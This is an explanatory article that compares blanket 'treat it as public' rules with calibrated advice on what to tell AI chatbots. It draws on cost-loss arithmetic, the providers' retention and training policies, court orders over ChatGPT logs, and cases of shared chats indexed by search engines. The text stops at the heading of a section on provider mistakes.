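# Worst-case rules and calibrated advice on what to tell an AI chatbot

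## The two kinds of advice and how to compare them

An AI chatbot, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini, is a program that answers messages in ordinary language. The popular ones run on their providers' computers, so whatever a person types, says or uploads leaves their device, and the provider usually stores it for a time. *AI chatbots and privacy* (ABC News, 2026) reported that people share medical and financial details with chatbots, and cited a June Pew Research Center survey in which about half of American adults said they had used an AI tool. Giving a chatbot information is disclosure, and exposure occurs if that information then reaches someone the user did not expect to see it. Public advice mostly tries to prevent exposure by limiting disclosure, either with one instruction for every message or with instructions that vary by case.

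Worst-case rules, which are blanket instructions to act as if the worst outcome will happen, are easy to find. In *Does AI Take Your Data?*, the National Cybersecurity Alliance, an American non-profit, likens chatbots to social media: "if you wouldn't post it, don't enter it into AI." It also compares chats to public forums and press releases. *Think Before You Share*, a page of tips from Malta's state information technology agency, MITA, ends with "If you wouldn't share something publicly, don't share it with an AI chatbot." In Tom's Guide's *Stop pasting this into AI*, columnist Elton Jones gives a personal rule: "assume anything you type could be seen by someone else."

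Calibrated advice matches its strength to the evidence on how likely and how bad each outcome is for a given service, account type and setting. *Your privacy and AI chatbots*, from the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada, is partly calibrated. Its tips differ in strength: users should "consider" deleting their chat history, should change names and other identifying details, and should never share pictures of minors. But it uses the same "may" or "could" for the risks that chats are stored, that they are used to train the system, and that one user's information is disclosed to another. Storage is routine, whereas Bradshaw (2026), in *How to judge (and minimise) the risk of using sensitive information*, states that there is no publicly documented case of a chatbot revealing an uploaded document to another user.

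Bradshaw, who writes for journalists, comes closer to the full definition. He proposes four questions about any piece of information: how much the model already knows about the subject, how bad disclosure would be, who or what besides the model could get access, and whether there is a safer way to do the task. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, takes the same approach in *Privacy Considerations with AI Tools* and rejects any one-size-fits-all recommendation. It contrasts asking for a summary of a television series with asking for help collating research on human rights abuses.

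Many advisers give both kinds of advice. The Ohio Attorney General's *Are there privacy risks with AI use?* (2026) suggests withholding anything you would not tell a stranger, then discusses training opt-outs, temporary chats and the stricter terms that may come with enterprise or paid accounts. MITA also recommends checking the privacy settings, then states its blanket rule.

### "Act as if" and "believe that"

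The instruction to treat a chat as public can be sound even though an ordinary chat is not public. Between 1985 and 1988, after the AIDS outbreak, the US Centers for Disease Control introduced "universal precautions", which told hospital staff to treat every patient as infected and to wear gloves and other barriers against bodily fluids. Staff could follow this rule without believing that every patient had HIV. Gloves were cheap, an infection could kill, and nobody could tell by looking who carried the virus, so taking the same precautions with every patient worked better than guessing who was infected.

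An instruction of this sort comes without a reason, so people infer one. Someone told to "treat it as public" may well conclude that the adviser knows of chats becoming public. Experiments on mobile phone masts show how this can happen. Wiedemann and Schütz (2005), in *The Precautionary Principle and Risk Perception*, gave 246 people in Innsbruck a short text on electromagnetic fields, which noted that existing limits protect the public adequately. Some versions added a precaution, such as keeping masts away from schools and hospitals or tightening the limits as Switzerland had done. People who read about a precaution felt more threatened than those who read only the basic text. The difference was statistically clear for two of the three precautions and borderline for the third. Officials had hoped such measures would calm people, but readers took them as a sign that the danger was real.

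A newer, larger experiment limits that finding. In *RF‐EMF Risk Perception and Trust in Radiation Protection Authorities*, Eggeling‐Böcker, Karabetsos and colleagues (2026) tested how 2,169 people in Germany and Greece responded to tips on reducing their own exposure while using a phone. These tips are closer to chatbot advice than a rule about where to put masts. They did not make people more worried or less trusting, and raised only the perceived risk of taking no precautions. Another group also read an explanation of the difference between precaution (acting on an unproven risk) and prevention (acting on a known one). The explanation did not lower perceived risk, and this group saw more risk than people given only basic information. An adviser therefore cannot count on an explanation to stop people from taking "act as if this is true" to mean "this is true". Neither experiment used wording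 as strong as "treat it as public", which names the bad outcome.

### The cost-loss rule

Whether "act as if" is good advice depends on what it costs to follow. Under the cost-loss rule, a person takes a precaution when the probability of harm times its size exceeds what the precaution costs. With a chatbot, the precaution is to withhold something, and the cost is the help that the person then goes without. Let p be the probability of exposure, L the loss if exposure happens, and B the benefit of telling. The rule is:

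withhold when p × L > B

Dividing both sides by L gives p > B/L, so B/L is the break-even probability: above it silence pays, and below it telling does.

The worst-case rule sets p to 1, which leaves "withhold when L > B". When B/L is 1 or more, the answer is worth at least as much as the loss from certain exposure, so both rules allow telling. When p is above B/L, both rules lead to withholding. They disagree only when p is below B/L and B/L is below 1. The worst-case rule then makes a person withhold something they would do better to say, and they forgo an expected net benefit of B − p × L. Since p cannot exceed 1, anyone who follows the worst-case rule and judges L correctly will never disclose something that the cost-loss rule would hold back. Any objection to the behaviour it produces must therefore be about the help people miss.

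Three examples show the band at work. All the numbers are invented, in dollars, and p is 1 in 10,000 throughout.

| What the user might type | B | L | p × L | B/L | Cost-loss rule | Worst-case rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A password | 0.01 | 2,000 | 0.20 | 1 in 200,000 | withhold | withhold |
| A medical question with the user's name | 20 | 5,000 | 0.50 | 1 in 250 | tell | withhold |
| The same question without the name | 20 | 10 | 0.001 | 2 | tell | tell |

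Including a password in a question never improves the answer, so B is close to zero and almost any risk outweighs it. The worst-case rule also gives the right advice about passwords, and it takes less calculation.

Suppose someone pastes in a blood test result, with their name at the top, and asks what it means. The explanation is worth 20 dollars to them, and it would cost them 5,000 if their employer saw the result. The expected loss is 50 cents. Because 5,000 is more than 20, the worst-case rule forbids the question, at a net cost of 19.50. The estimate of p can be rough. Asking would be worthwhile even if the true p were almost forty times higher.

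Deleting the name takes a few seconds, leaves the answer as good as before and cuts the expected loss from 50 cents to a tenth of a cent. Even certain exposure would then cost less than the answer is worth. This is data minimisation, the removal or blurring of details that the task does not need. It is the best defence of the worst-case rule, because people can follow the rule and still get their answer when the sensitive detail is easy to remove. Advisers of both kinds recommend it. The National Cybersecurity Alliance suggests vague or generic inputs, and the Canadian commissioner suggests aliases. Bradshaw cautions that a combination of ordinary details can identify a person even without a name. The true L of an "anonymous" question may therefore be well above 10 dollars. MITA's tips are stricter than MITA's own rule, because they forbid health, legal and mental health information even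 in questions that identify nobody.

Herley (2009), in *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities*, applied the same arithmetic to computer security advice in general. Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, argued that advice is worth giving only if following it takes less effort than Δp × H, the reduction in the chance of harm times the size of the harm. If p is the share of users harmed, advisers who quote the worst case overstate the average harm by a factor of 1/p. For phishing (fake messages or sites that trick people into giving up passwords), he put p at 0.37% of users a year, so the factor is about 270. If each victim loses ten hours to the clean-up, the average user loses 2.22 minutes a year, while checking web addresses for one minute a day takes 365 minutes a year. Herley concluded that people who ignored such advice understood the risks better than the people giving it.

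Herley's version also shows what goes wrong when someone takes the worst-case rule as a fact. Opting out of training, deleting a chat or choosing a temporary one is worthwhile if it lowers p enough. But someone who believes that every chat is public whatever the settings will take Δp to be zero for each of these steps, so the only precaution left is not to tell the chatbot. The National Cybersecurity Alliance evidently does not believe this itself, since it recommends a long, unique password and multi-factor authentication for the AI account, which would do little to protect chats that were already public.

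In *Worst-Case Thinking Makes Us Nuts, Not Safe*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2010) was writing about terrorism and airport screening, but two of his points also apply here. He argued that worst-case thinking is only half of a cost-benefit equation and that it can support any position or its opposite. For someone with chest pain, the worst outcome of telling a chatbot is that an employer finds out, and the worst outcome of keeping quiet is an untreated heart attack. Treating both outcomes as certain doesn't help that person decide, because the decision depends on how likely each one is, which worst-case thinking ignores.

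Defenders of the rule can reply that nobody outside the companies knows the odds. Jennifer King, a privacy researcher at Stanford, told ABC News that outsiders cannot see what companies do with chats once they use them for training, or what data they remove first. The National Cybersecurity Alliance warns against trusting the training opt-out as an "ultimate failsafe". But if every plausible value of p lies below B/L, as in the blood test example, the user can still ask the question without knowing p. If the plausible values fall on both sides of B/L, caution is reasonable. For a journalist with a list of a predator's victims, L is so large that B/L may be too small for anyone to be sure that p is below it, so the worst-case rule is justified.

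### Several routes, each with its own odds

Information can get out in several ways, which a single p doesn't show. Bradshaw separates the model's own answers from shared links, access by company staff, hacked servers or accounts, and legal orders. Each route has its own probability and its own loss, since the loss depends on whether the reader is, for example, a stranger on the provider's safety team or the user's employer. The cost-loss rule then favors withholding information when p₁ × L₁ + p₂ × L₂ + … exceeds B. This sum counts a loss twice if the same secret gets out by two routes, but the error is negligible when the probabilities are small.

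Here is the named blood test again, with more invented numbers.

| Route | p | L (dollars) | p × L (dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A reviewer at the provider reads it | 1 in 1,000 | 20 | 0.02 |
| A breach puts it online | 1 in 20,000 | 5,000 | 0.25 |
| Someone the user knows opens it on the user's device | 1 in 500 | 1,000 | 2.00 |
| Another user draws it out of a trained model | 1 in 10 million | 5,000 | 0.0005 |

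The total expected loss is about 2.27 dollars, still far below the 20 dollars that the answer is worth. The breakdown matters more than the total. On these figures, opting out of training reduces the expected loss by a twentieth of a cent, while locking the phone reduces it by up to two dollars. "Treat it as public" can't show a user this difference, because it treats every route by which the information could get out as the same certain publication.

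The emphasis on the device has some support outside the invented table. A Washington Post review, which ran in the Daily Herald as *Your boss, tech companies and police can read your chatbot conversations*, found a dozen court cases over two years in which the public record cited chatbot transcripts. In many, police or an opposing party had found the transcript on the user's own device. The dozen known cases are a minimum and don't establish a rate, but they show that transcripts can be exposed in a way that no provider setting would have prevented.

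### How closely advice can match the odds

The word "calibrated" comes from forecasting. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rained on about 30% of the days on which they gave a 30% chance of rain. Checking this takes many forecasts and a record of what happened. A forecaster who gives the yearly average chance of rain every morning is calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide whether to carry an umbrella. An average exposure rate for "chatbots" would be unhelpful for the same reason, since p varies with the service, the account and the message. Bradshaw contrasts a document on Microsoft's hiring policies with a list of little-known names. If both entered a model's training data, the Microsoft document would be lost among thousands of others, while there would be almost no other text about the names. He reasons from how the models work and gives no measured rate for either.

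Advice on chatbots can be calibrated only roughly, because no provider publishes how often chats reach people their users did not expect, though some publish figures on government requests. OpenAI reported that it received 75 government requests for the content of chats between July and December 2025, and disclosed content from 84 accounts. Compared with the more than 1 billion weekly users in OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI*, that is about 1 account in 12 million over six months, or somewhat more often, because the user count is more recent than the request data. Anthropic reported two content requests, covering eight accounts, for the same six months.

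These are averages over everyone, and a person under criminal investigation faces quite different odds. They also change quickly. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* gives 146 content requests for January to June 2026, nearly double the previous half-year. The averages cover only government requests, so they leave out the court order, which Bradshaw mentions, that made OpenAI hand millions of chats to news organisations in a private copyright lawsuit.

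So calibrated guidance on chatbots cannot put a percentage on each risk, but it can rank the routes, separate what is routine from what is rare or undocumented, and show which settings affect each route. That would be enough in the blood test example, where a fortyfold error in p did not change the decision.

### Behaviour and understanding

A comparison of the two kinds of advice needs to measure both behaviour and understanding. The behaviour to measure is whether people withhold what they should and still ask what they would benefit from asking. Adherence, meaning doing what the advice says, is only part of this, because a person who follows the worst-case rule exactly and never asks about the blood test is worse off. People understand the advice if they know what the risk is, where it comes from and roughly how likely it is.

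Safe behaviour and accurate beliefs about risk don't always go together. Someone may keep passwords out of a chatbot because they wrongly think it will recite them to the next user. Someone else may know the odds of a breach quite well and paste a password in anyway to save a minute. A researcher who looks only at what people type will rate the first person higher, while one who only quizzes them will rate the second higher.

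## What providers do with a message

Suppose the person with the blood test sends it to ChatGPT from a free personal account, as a PDF with their name at the top. OpenAI describes what it does with such messages on help pages updated in October and November 2026 and in a privacy policy from May 2026. A user can work out from these how long OpenAI will keep the test result, who may open it and which of the user's choices affect this.

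### One message in a personal account

OpenAI keeps the message in the user's account until the user deletes it. Archiving the chat does not change this, according to OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*. The company also records the time, device and IP address, and uses the IP address to estimate the user's location, according to its *US privacy policy* (2026). Removing the name from the PDF therefore does little to hide the user from OpenAI, which knows whose account the file came from, but it protects them from anyone who later sees the text without the account.

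When a user deletes a ChatGPT chat, it disappears from their account at once, and OpenAI schedules it for permanent deletion within 30 days. OpenAI keeps the chat longer if security or the law requires it, and also keeps any copy it has already "de-identified" by removing identifying details and cutting the link to the account. ChatGPT can save uploaded files, such as PDFs, separately in a Library, where they remain after the chat is deleted.

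ChatGPT also has a memory, which stores facts about the user for later chats. Zaman and Hoque (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, analysed 179,057 conversations that 1,057 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan had donated. They searched the message just before each saved memory for requests such as "remember this" in four languages, allowing for typing errors. More than 95% of the memories followed a message with no such request. About a fifth of the conversations contained personal health information, and saved memories tended to record a passing symptom as a lasting diagnosis.

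The search could miss requests that users phrased unusually or made earlier in the chat, but missed requests are unlikely to account for most of the 95%. The participants came from a paid crowdwork site, so the figures don't describe all users. OpenAI lists deleting chats and deleting saved memories as separate controls, so a user who wants the blood test gone should check the chat, the Library and the memory.

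OpenAI monitors what people type for fraud, illegal activity and misuse. If it bans an account or a piece of content, it may keep the data after the user has deleted it. Users can start a Temporary Chat, which stays out of their history and memory and isn't used for training, but OpenAI may still keep a copy for up to 30 days for safety purposes.

People also read some chats. OpenAI allows a limited number of staff and contractors to open them to investigate abuse or a security incident, give support, handle legal matters, or improve its models. Opting out of training removes only the last reason. OpenAI says it logs every access, and it asks users not to enter sensitive information that they wouldn't want someone to review or use. The reviewers are trained and have a duty of confidentiality, so they are a much smaller threat than the general public, even though OpenAI's request sounds like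 a worst-case rule.

Training on data from personal accounts is on by default, but the user can turn it off in the data controls. The data can include the user's prompts, the model's answers, images and files.

Finally, OpenAI may pass a chat to the authorities or other third parties. It does this when the law requires, and it reserves the right to do so on its own judgement, for example if it decides that a user broke its terms or that someone's safety is at risk. OpenAI's published counts of government requests leave out anything it shares voluntarily.

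### The same message in a work account

Several of these steps differ for enterprise accounts. By default, OpenAI does not train on chats from ChatGPT Business, Enterprise, Edu or Healthcare workspaces, or on data from its API, which developers use to build its models into their own software. Administrators of Enterprise and Edu workspaces decide how long to keep chats. Some business customers of the API have a "zero data retention" agreement, under which OpenAI stores neither the prompts nor the answers.

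The administrators of a business account can also read what its members type. In the blood test example, the 5,000-dollar loss came from the employer seeing the result. A work account makes it less likely that an OpenAI reviewer or a future model will see the test, but more likely that the employer will. The advice to use the enterprise version therefore suits a client's contract but not an employee's own medical records. OpenAI may also tell an employer that somebody has opened a personal account with a company email address.

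The Ohio Attorney General's guidance mentions stricter terms for "enterprise or paid" accounts, but Mireshghallah and Li (2025), in *Position*, found that OpenAI trained by default on chats from ChatGPT Plus, a paid personal plan, as it did on chats from free accounts. OpenAI still exempts only its business products by default.

### Six providers compared

Other providers follow the same broad pattern with different numbers. The most systematic comparison is *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King, Klyman and colleagues, 2025). The Stanford team, led by Jennifer King, coded 28 documents from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI as they stood in May 2025, and had a second person check each coding. They also took account of a change Anthropic announced that August. Mireshghallah and Li, writing in September 2025, covered xAI, the maker of the Grok chatbot, and looked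 more closely at chats that users rate or that safety systems flag.

In the table below, the OpenAI row gives the company's terms in October and November 2026, except for the entry on ratings, which dates from 2025. The other rows date from 2025, and those companies may have changed their terms since. A dash means neither paper gives an answer.

| Provider | Date and source | Trains on personal chats by default | Opt-out | Retention without opting out | Retention after opting out | Exceptions |
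|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (ChatGPT) | Oct–Nov 2026, OpenAI; ratings 2025, Mireshghallah and Li | Yes | Yes, in settings | Until the user deletes the chat, then up to 30 days | The same | Rating an answer can release the whole chat for training despite an opt-out; banned content may stay longer |
| Anthropic (Claude) | Sept 2025, Mireshghallah and Li | Yes | Yes | 5 years | 30 days | Rated chats: up to 10 years. Flagged prompts: up to 2 years, and their safety scores up to 7 |
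| Google (Gemini) | 2025, King and colleagues; Mireshghallah and Li | Yes | Yes, but hard to find | 18 months; users can choose 3 or 36 | – | Chats that human reviewers have seen: 3 years, even if the user deletes them |
| Microsoft (Copilot) | May 2025, King and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Limited, length not given | – | No training on the contents of uploaded files or on signed-in users under 18 |
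| Meta (Meta AI) | May 2025, King and colleagues | Yes | None clearly stated | As long as Meta needs it | – | – |
| xAI (Grok) | Sept 2025, Mireshghallah and Li | Yes | Yes, in the settings of the social network X | – | – | Training on past chats cannot be undone; xAI can still see "private" chats for moderation |

The effect of opting out of training depends on the provider. At Anthropic, it also cuts retention from five years to 30 days. At OpenAI, it doesn't change retention, and the user has to delete a chat to shorten how long it is kept. King's team found no clear way to opt out at Meta, so withholding the information was the only dependable precaution there.

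Some entries depend on judgement calls that are not obvious from the entries themselves. King and colleagues mark Google as offering an opt-out, yet they write that Google gives no clear route to one. Mireshghallah and Li explain how these can both be true. The control is on a separate activity page, among the settings for dozens of other Google services. King and colleagues also list OpenAI as keeping chats "indefinitely", by which they mean until the user deletes them, but a reader could easily think that deletion does nothing.

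The companies' wording adds to the confusion. King and colleagues concluded that a company that says it "may" train on chats should be presumed to do so unless it says otherwise. They also found that the main privacy policy was rarely enough, so an adviser who reads only that policy will miss things the company has disclosed elsewhere. They needed six documents for OpenAI. For Amazon, they relied on a notice inside the chatbot because the company's written policies did not mention training on chats.

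A study of privacy policies cannot show whether companies follow them or what the policies omit. Only Google and OpenAI described using people to review chats for training, but King's team cites reporters who spoke to contract workers reviewing chats for Meta. The workers routinely saw details that identified users, and the reporters identified at least one person from the material. Only Microsoft described removing names, phone numbers and similar details from chats before training.

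### Anthropic's change of default

Until September 2025, Anthropic did not train its models on a person's chats with Claude unless that person had agreed or reported the material to the company. It kept ordinary chats for 30 days. In August 2025 it announced that it would train on chats from its Free, Pro and Max accounts unless the user opted out. Mireshghallah and Li give 28 September as the deadline. Anthropic extended retention to five years for users who did not opt out. Customers on commercial terms kept their existing protections.

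Advice that had been accurate in July was wrong by October. "Claude won't train on your chats unless you agree" was now true only for people who had found the setting and switched it off. "Anthropic keeps chats for 30 days" was wrong for everyone else, whose chats could now be kept for about five years. People who had picked Claude for its privacy terms had the most to lose from believing either statement.

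The terms "opt-in" and "opt-out" are easy to confuse. In their analysis, King and colleagues correctly describe the change as a move from opt-in to opt-out, but they reverse the terms in a footnote. "On unless you switch it off" would be harder to misread than "opt-out".

Longer retention matters more than training, at least on the invented figures used earlier for the blood test. If the 25-cent expected loss from a breach is for one year of storage, the expected loss is $1.25 for five years and about two cents for 30 days. The expected loss from training is only a twentieth of a cent. Opting out is therefore worth about $1.23 for perhaps a minute's effort, and nearly all of that comes from shorter storage, so someone who saw the setting only as protection against training would undervalue it.

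A user could also lose the benefit without noticing, because giving an answer a thumbs up or thumbs down allowed Anthropic to keep that conversation for up to ten years, regardless of the user's training setting.

### The order that stopped OpenAI deleting chats

A court imposed the other change of 2025 on OpenAI. The New York Times and other publishers are suing the company for training its models on their articles. On 13 May 2025 Ona Wang, a magistrate judge in New York, ordered OpenAI to preserve output logs that it would otherwise have deleted, including logs that users had asked it to delete. In *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights*, Maatman, Donoho and Ryan report that Wang thought it was too early to weigh whether the demand was proportionate, and that she refused a few days later to reconsider.

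The publishers wanted the deleted chats in case they showed ChatGPT reproducing articles. OpenAI called this speculation. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in June. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025) reported that he found it a "permissible inference" that some people delete chats because they have used them to infringe copyright.

The order covered Free, Plus, Pro and Team users, along with API customers without a zero data retention agreement. It did not cover Enterprise or Edu customers, as OpenAI told users on 5 June in *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025). For several months, then, deleting a chat had a different result on a free account than on an Enterprise account.

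The duty ended on 26 September 2025, under an agreement between the parties that the court approved on 9 October. The *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York, 2025) still required OpenAI to keep the logs it had already set aside, except those from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. OpenAI also agreed to keep preserving logs from accounts linked to web domains that the publishers had identified.

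OpenAI says that the remaining data runs from April to September 2025. It presumably starts in April because chats that users had deleted up to 30 days before the order had not yet been erased. In October 2025 the company said that only a small legal and security team could open the data and that it would not hand the data to the Times or the court "at this time".

The claim that OpenAI deletes chats within 30 days was true in early 2025, false for most personal users that summer, and true again for new deletions from late September. Mireshghallah and Li's warning that ChatGPT's consumer users could not delete their data also went out of date. It was correct under the order, but was no longer true for new chats by the time the court recorded the agreement in October.

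Other chats did leave the company. Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to give the publishers 20 million logs from December 2022 to November 2024, and Judge Stein affirmed the order in January 2026. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) lists the protections Judge Wang relied on: a sample of 20 million out of tens of billions, the removal of identifying details, and a protective order limiting how the parties may use the logs. Since "tens of billions" is at least ten billion, any particular log had no more than about a 1 in 500 chance of being in the sample. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that the judge ordered OpenAI to hand over another 88 million logs in March 2026.

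The sample of 20 million left out temporary chats, deleted chats and Enterprise logs, according to the law firm Anderson Kill. The publishers would therefore not have received a conversation about the blood test if the person had used a Temporary Chat or deleted the conversation before OpenAI drew the sample. Under another order in the same lawsuit, however, deleting a chat did not erase it.

### Police, opponents and legal privilege

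The copyright case concerns bulk data about strangers. A person in legal trouble faces a more direct risk, because the other side wants that person's chats in particular. Two American rules might keep those chats out of the case. Attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications between a client and a lawyer made to get legal advice, and the work product doctrine protects material prepared for a lawsuit.

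Bradley Heppner, a defendant in a federal fraud case in New York, discussed his situation with the consumer version of Claude. Manatt's *Clicking "Ask AI" Can Nix Privilege, Court Warns* reports that the government found the conversations on his devices while searching his home when he was arrested. His lawyer argued that Heppner had put information from counsel into the prompts, written them to get legal advice, and later shared the results with counsel.

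In *United States v. Heppner*, Judge Jed Rakoff ruled on 10 February 2026 that neither privilege nor the work product doctrine protected Heppner's communications with Claude. He explained why a week later in a memorandum (Rakoff, 2026). According to O'Melveny's *S.D.N.Y. First-of-its-Kind Ruling* (2026), his two main grounds were that the communications were not confidential, which ruled out privilege, and that Heppner had not acted on his lawyer's instructions, which ruled out work product protection.

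Venable's *AI, Privilege, and the Heppner Ruling* (2026) argues that some commentators overstate the ruling when they say any use of AI on a legal matter forfeits protection, since the judge applied ordinary principles that aren't specific to AI. Both of his grounds could lead to a different result on different facts. AI Law Wiki's *United States v Heppner* suggests that a lawyer who directs a client's use of AI may be able to claim privilege, and that courts may treat enterprise tools with confidentiality terms differently. It pairs the case with *Warner v. Gilbarco*, in which a court protected work product prepared with AI.

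Courts disagree about whether privilege covers conversations with an AI chatbot. In June 2026, the Israeli business newspaper Globes reported that a Texas court had held that privilege did cover consulting ChatGPT in a commercial dispute (גיל, 2026, *התייעצתם עם AI לפני שפניתם לעו"ד. תצטרכו לחשוף את השיחה?*). Trial courts don't bind one another, so people can't know in advance which view their judge will take.

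For someone facing charges or a lawsuit, worst-case rules and calibrated advice are nearly the same. An opponent is likely to look for the chats, the loss could be a conviction, and a conversation with a lawyer offers much of the same help with far better protection. Under the cost-loss rule, this person should keep the details of the case out of a consumer chatbot. The rule doesn't lead to the same advice for the much larger group of people who want to know what a clause in a lease means.

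No account setting would have stopped the government from getting the chats on Heppner's devices, though the type of account might have affected the ruling on confidentiality. Advice for people in legal trouble therefore has to cover their devices, the type of account they use and the role of their lawyer. A page about opting out of training doesn't cover any of these well.

### How often models repeat their training data

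There is less evidence about how often chats are exposed through the model itself than through any other route. Tao, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models*, cite several studies showing that models can reproduce passages of their training data word for word, and add that the risk is greatest when someone writes prompts designed to draw the text out. Neither they nor Mireshghallah and Li say how often models repeat users' chats, and providers don't publish a rate. Bradshaw found no documented case involving uploaded documents, and there is little public evidence beyond that.

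The copyright case offers some indirect evidence that ChatGPT has reproduced text from news articles and books. OpenAI built a filter to block it from reproducing protected text, which the company probably wouldn't have done if this had never happened. The extra 88 million logs date from before the filter.

Сизов (2026), in *OpenAI приховував докази в судовому процесі щодо авторських прав ChatGPT*, reports the publishers' allegation that OpenAI had already gathered about 78 million de-identified chats and used them internally to measure how far ChatGPT was infringing authors' rights. ABC News' *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI* (2026) reported in July that the publishers had asked the judge to punish the company for hiding and destroying evidence. If the allegation about the chats is right, the "de-identified" exception to deletion can cover tens of millions of chats.

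A rate for news articles would still be a poor guide to chats. Other sites copy and quote a well-known article, so the same sentences appear many times in a model's training data, while a blood test from a chat would usually appear once. Even so, Bradshaw's list of little-known names is a reason for some caution.

Mireshghallah and Li argue that researchers have paid too much attention to this route. They classified 1,322 papers on AI and privacy from 2016 to 2025 and found that 92% dealt with memorised training data or with cryptographic protection against leaks of chats. Less than 8% dealt with other dangers, such as AI agents passing on data or models inferring personal facts from harmless text. These figures don't measure how often each harm occurs, but the neglected dangers limit what data minimisation can achieve. Tao and colleagues cite research in which models inferred personal attributes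 with 85% accuracy.

Training on a chat is also hard to reverse, because deleting the chat or opting out later doesn't remove what a model has already learned from it. It's therefore safer to change the setting before sending the blood test.

### Advice that goes out of date

Anyone who gives calibrated guidance about chatbots has to keep up with changes to providers' privacy policies. Tao and colleagues collected 74 versions of these policies and 115 related documents from 11 AI providers in five countries, up to August 2025. Comparing each version with the one before, they found 3,463 changes to individual sentences.

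OpenAI had 22 versions between February 2021 and June 2025, or about one every two and a half months. Anthropic had 13 between February 2023 and May 2025, a slightly higher rate. Many edits, such as replacing "personal information" with "personal data", made little practical difference, so the number that could affect a user's decision is much smaller. An adviser still has to read them all to find the ones that matter.

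The policies are also hard to read. They averaged 3,346 words, about 54% longer than the average policy for ordinary software in 2019, and required a college education or more to understand. About three-quarters of the sentences in the 2025 versions contained a vague word such as "might" or "sometimes". Reading one policy takes about 13 minutes at 250 words a minute, and King's team found many of the important details in help pages instead.

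The worst-case rule avoids all this work. "Treat it as public" was equally good advice before and after Anthropic's change and the court order. Outdated calibrated guidance can also lead people to disclose too much. A person who read in October 2025 that Claude didn't train on chats might have disclosed something because of it, with no way to tell from the statement that it was out of date. Neither change harmed anyone who had kept the information to themselves.

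The worst-case rule needs no upkeep because it contains no information about providers. A Claude user will not learn from it that one setting cuts retention by a factor of about 60, and an employee will not learn that the company's administrators can read a work account. It would not have led anyone to the copy of the PDF in the Library. These details matter most to people who have already sent something sensitive, and the rule gives them no next step.

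Keeping advice current also takes less work than it seems, because one adviser can read the policies for everybody. Tao and colleagues found that providers tend to update their policies when they launch products, and some time after regulators act. They present this as a correlation, but it suggests when to check the policies again. Advice that nobody maintains, such as a newspaper column or a training slide, is a harder problem because people keep reading it long after it was written.

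The wording of guidance also affects whether it stays accurate. "OpenAI deletes chats within 30 days" became false in May 2025. Adding "unless security or the law requires it to keep them", an exception OpenAI had already stated, would have kept the sentence true throughout the court order. A sentence about Anthropic's default would have become false whatever exceptions it included, because the default itself changed. An adviser could have dated that sentence or replaced it with "look in the settings to see whether training is on", which was correct before and after the change. That instruction stays accurate because it leaves the checking to the user, and a user who never looks is left with whatever default the provider has chosen.

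## Chats that did become public

Default settings matter most when they make chats public. By August 2025, search engines had indexed more than 370,000 conversations with xAI's chatbot Grok, so anyone could read them. The worst-case rule was true for those chats. Other chats have reached strangers since 2023 because a provider made a mistake, an intruder stole them, or a company handling them passed them on. The advice that could have helped depends on the cause, since users can avoid a share button but can't fix a provider's database.

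### Shared links that search engines found

Pressing "Share" in Grok creates a link to the conversation that people can send to a friend or to their own email. xAI published those links on Grok's website, where search engines could index them. Nolan (2025), in *Thousands of private user conversations with Elon Musk's Grok AI chatbot*, reported that the button carried no notice that the chat could become public. The indexed chats included medical and psychological questions, business details and at least one password. Forbes, which first reported the story, contacted two of the users, and neither had known that their chats were public. Nolan names nobody who suffered a loss and reports no change by xAI, which had not yet answered Fortune's questions.

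ChatGPT users had to choose a chat to share and then tick an extra box labelled "Make this chat discoverable". According to Windows Central's *ChatGPT chats won't show up on Google anymore*, many people seem to have misunderstood the box or ticked it by accident, and almost 4,500 chats appeared in Google's results. CPO Magazine reported that the only apparent warning about search engines was in small grey type, and that some chats contained enough detail to identify the user.

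OpenAI had removed the option by 5 August 2025 (Morris 2025, *OpenAI will no longer let ChatGPT conversations be discoverable on Google*). The company's security chief called it "a short-lived experiment" and said OpenAI was working to get the pages out of search engines, according to MediaPost's *OpenAI Flips Switch After Google Indexes Private Chats In Search*. However, the marketing agency Growtika reported in *ChatGPT Chats Were Indexed, Then Removed From Search, But Still Remain Online* (2025) that the Internet Archive, which saves copies of web pages, had already stored more than 100,000 shared chats.

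Google had the same problem in 2023, when conversations with Bard, the forerunner of Gemini, appeared in its search results. Nezhad, Castro and Arroyo (2026), in *Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use*, note that reports later linked this to Bard's share function. Google removed the chats from its results that year. In Meta's AI app, sharing a chat posted it to Discover, a public feed inside the app, and Google indexed those posts too. Nolan reports that many users didn't realise they were publishing anything, but gives no count for either company. In August 2025 Meta still allowed search engines to index shared chats.

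Someone who followed the worst-case rule from the start would have had nothing embarrassing to share. But the rule doesn't mention the share button, and a person who believed every chat was already public would see no extra risk in pressing it. Calibrated guidance could have covered all four products with one sentence warning that a shared link may be open to everyone and advising people to read a chat as a stranger would before sharing it. That advice is as strict as the worst-case rule but applies only to the few chats that people share.

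When OpenAI removed the box, it protected users better than either kind of advice could have, because nobody could then tick it by mistake, including people who read no advice. The box may have limited the damage while it existed, since ChatGPT had far more users than Grok and far fewer indexed chats. The size of that gap is uncertain, because Grok's total is about 80 times the 4,500 ChatGPT chats found through Google but less than four times the 100,000 in the Internet Archive.

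### Mistakes by providers

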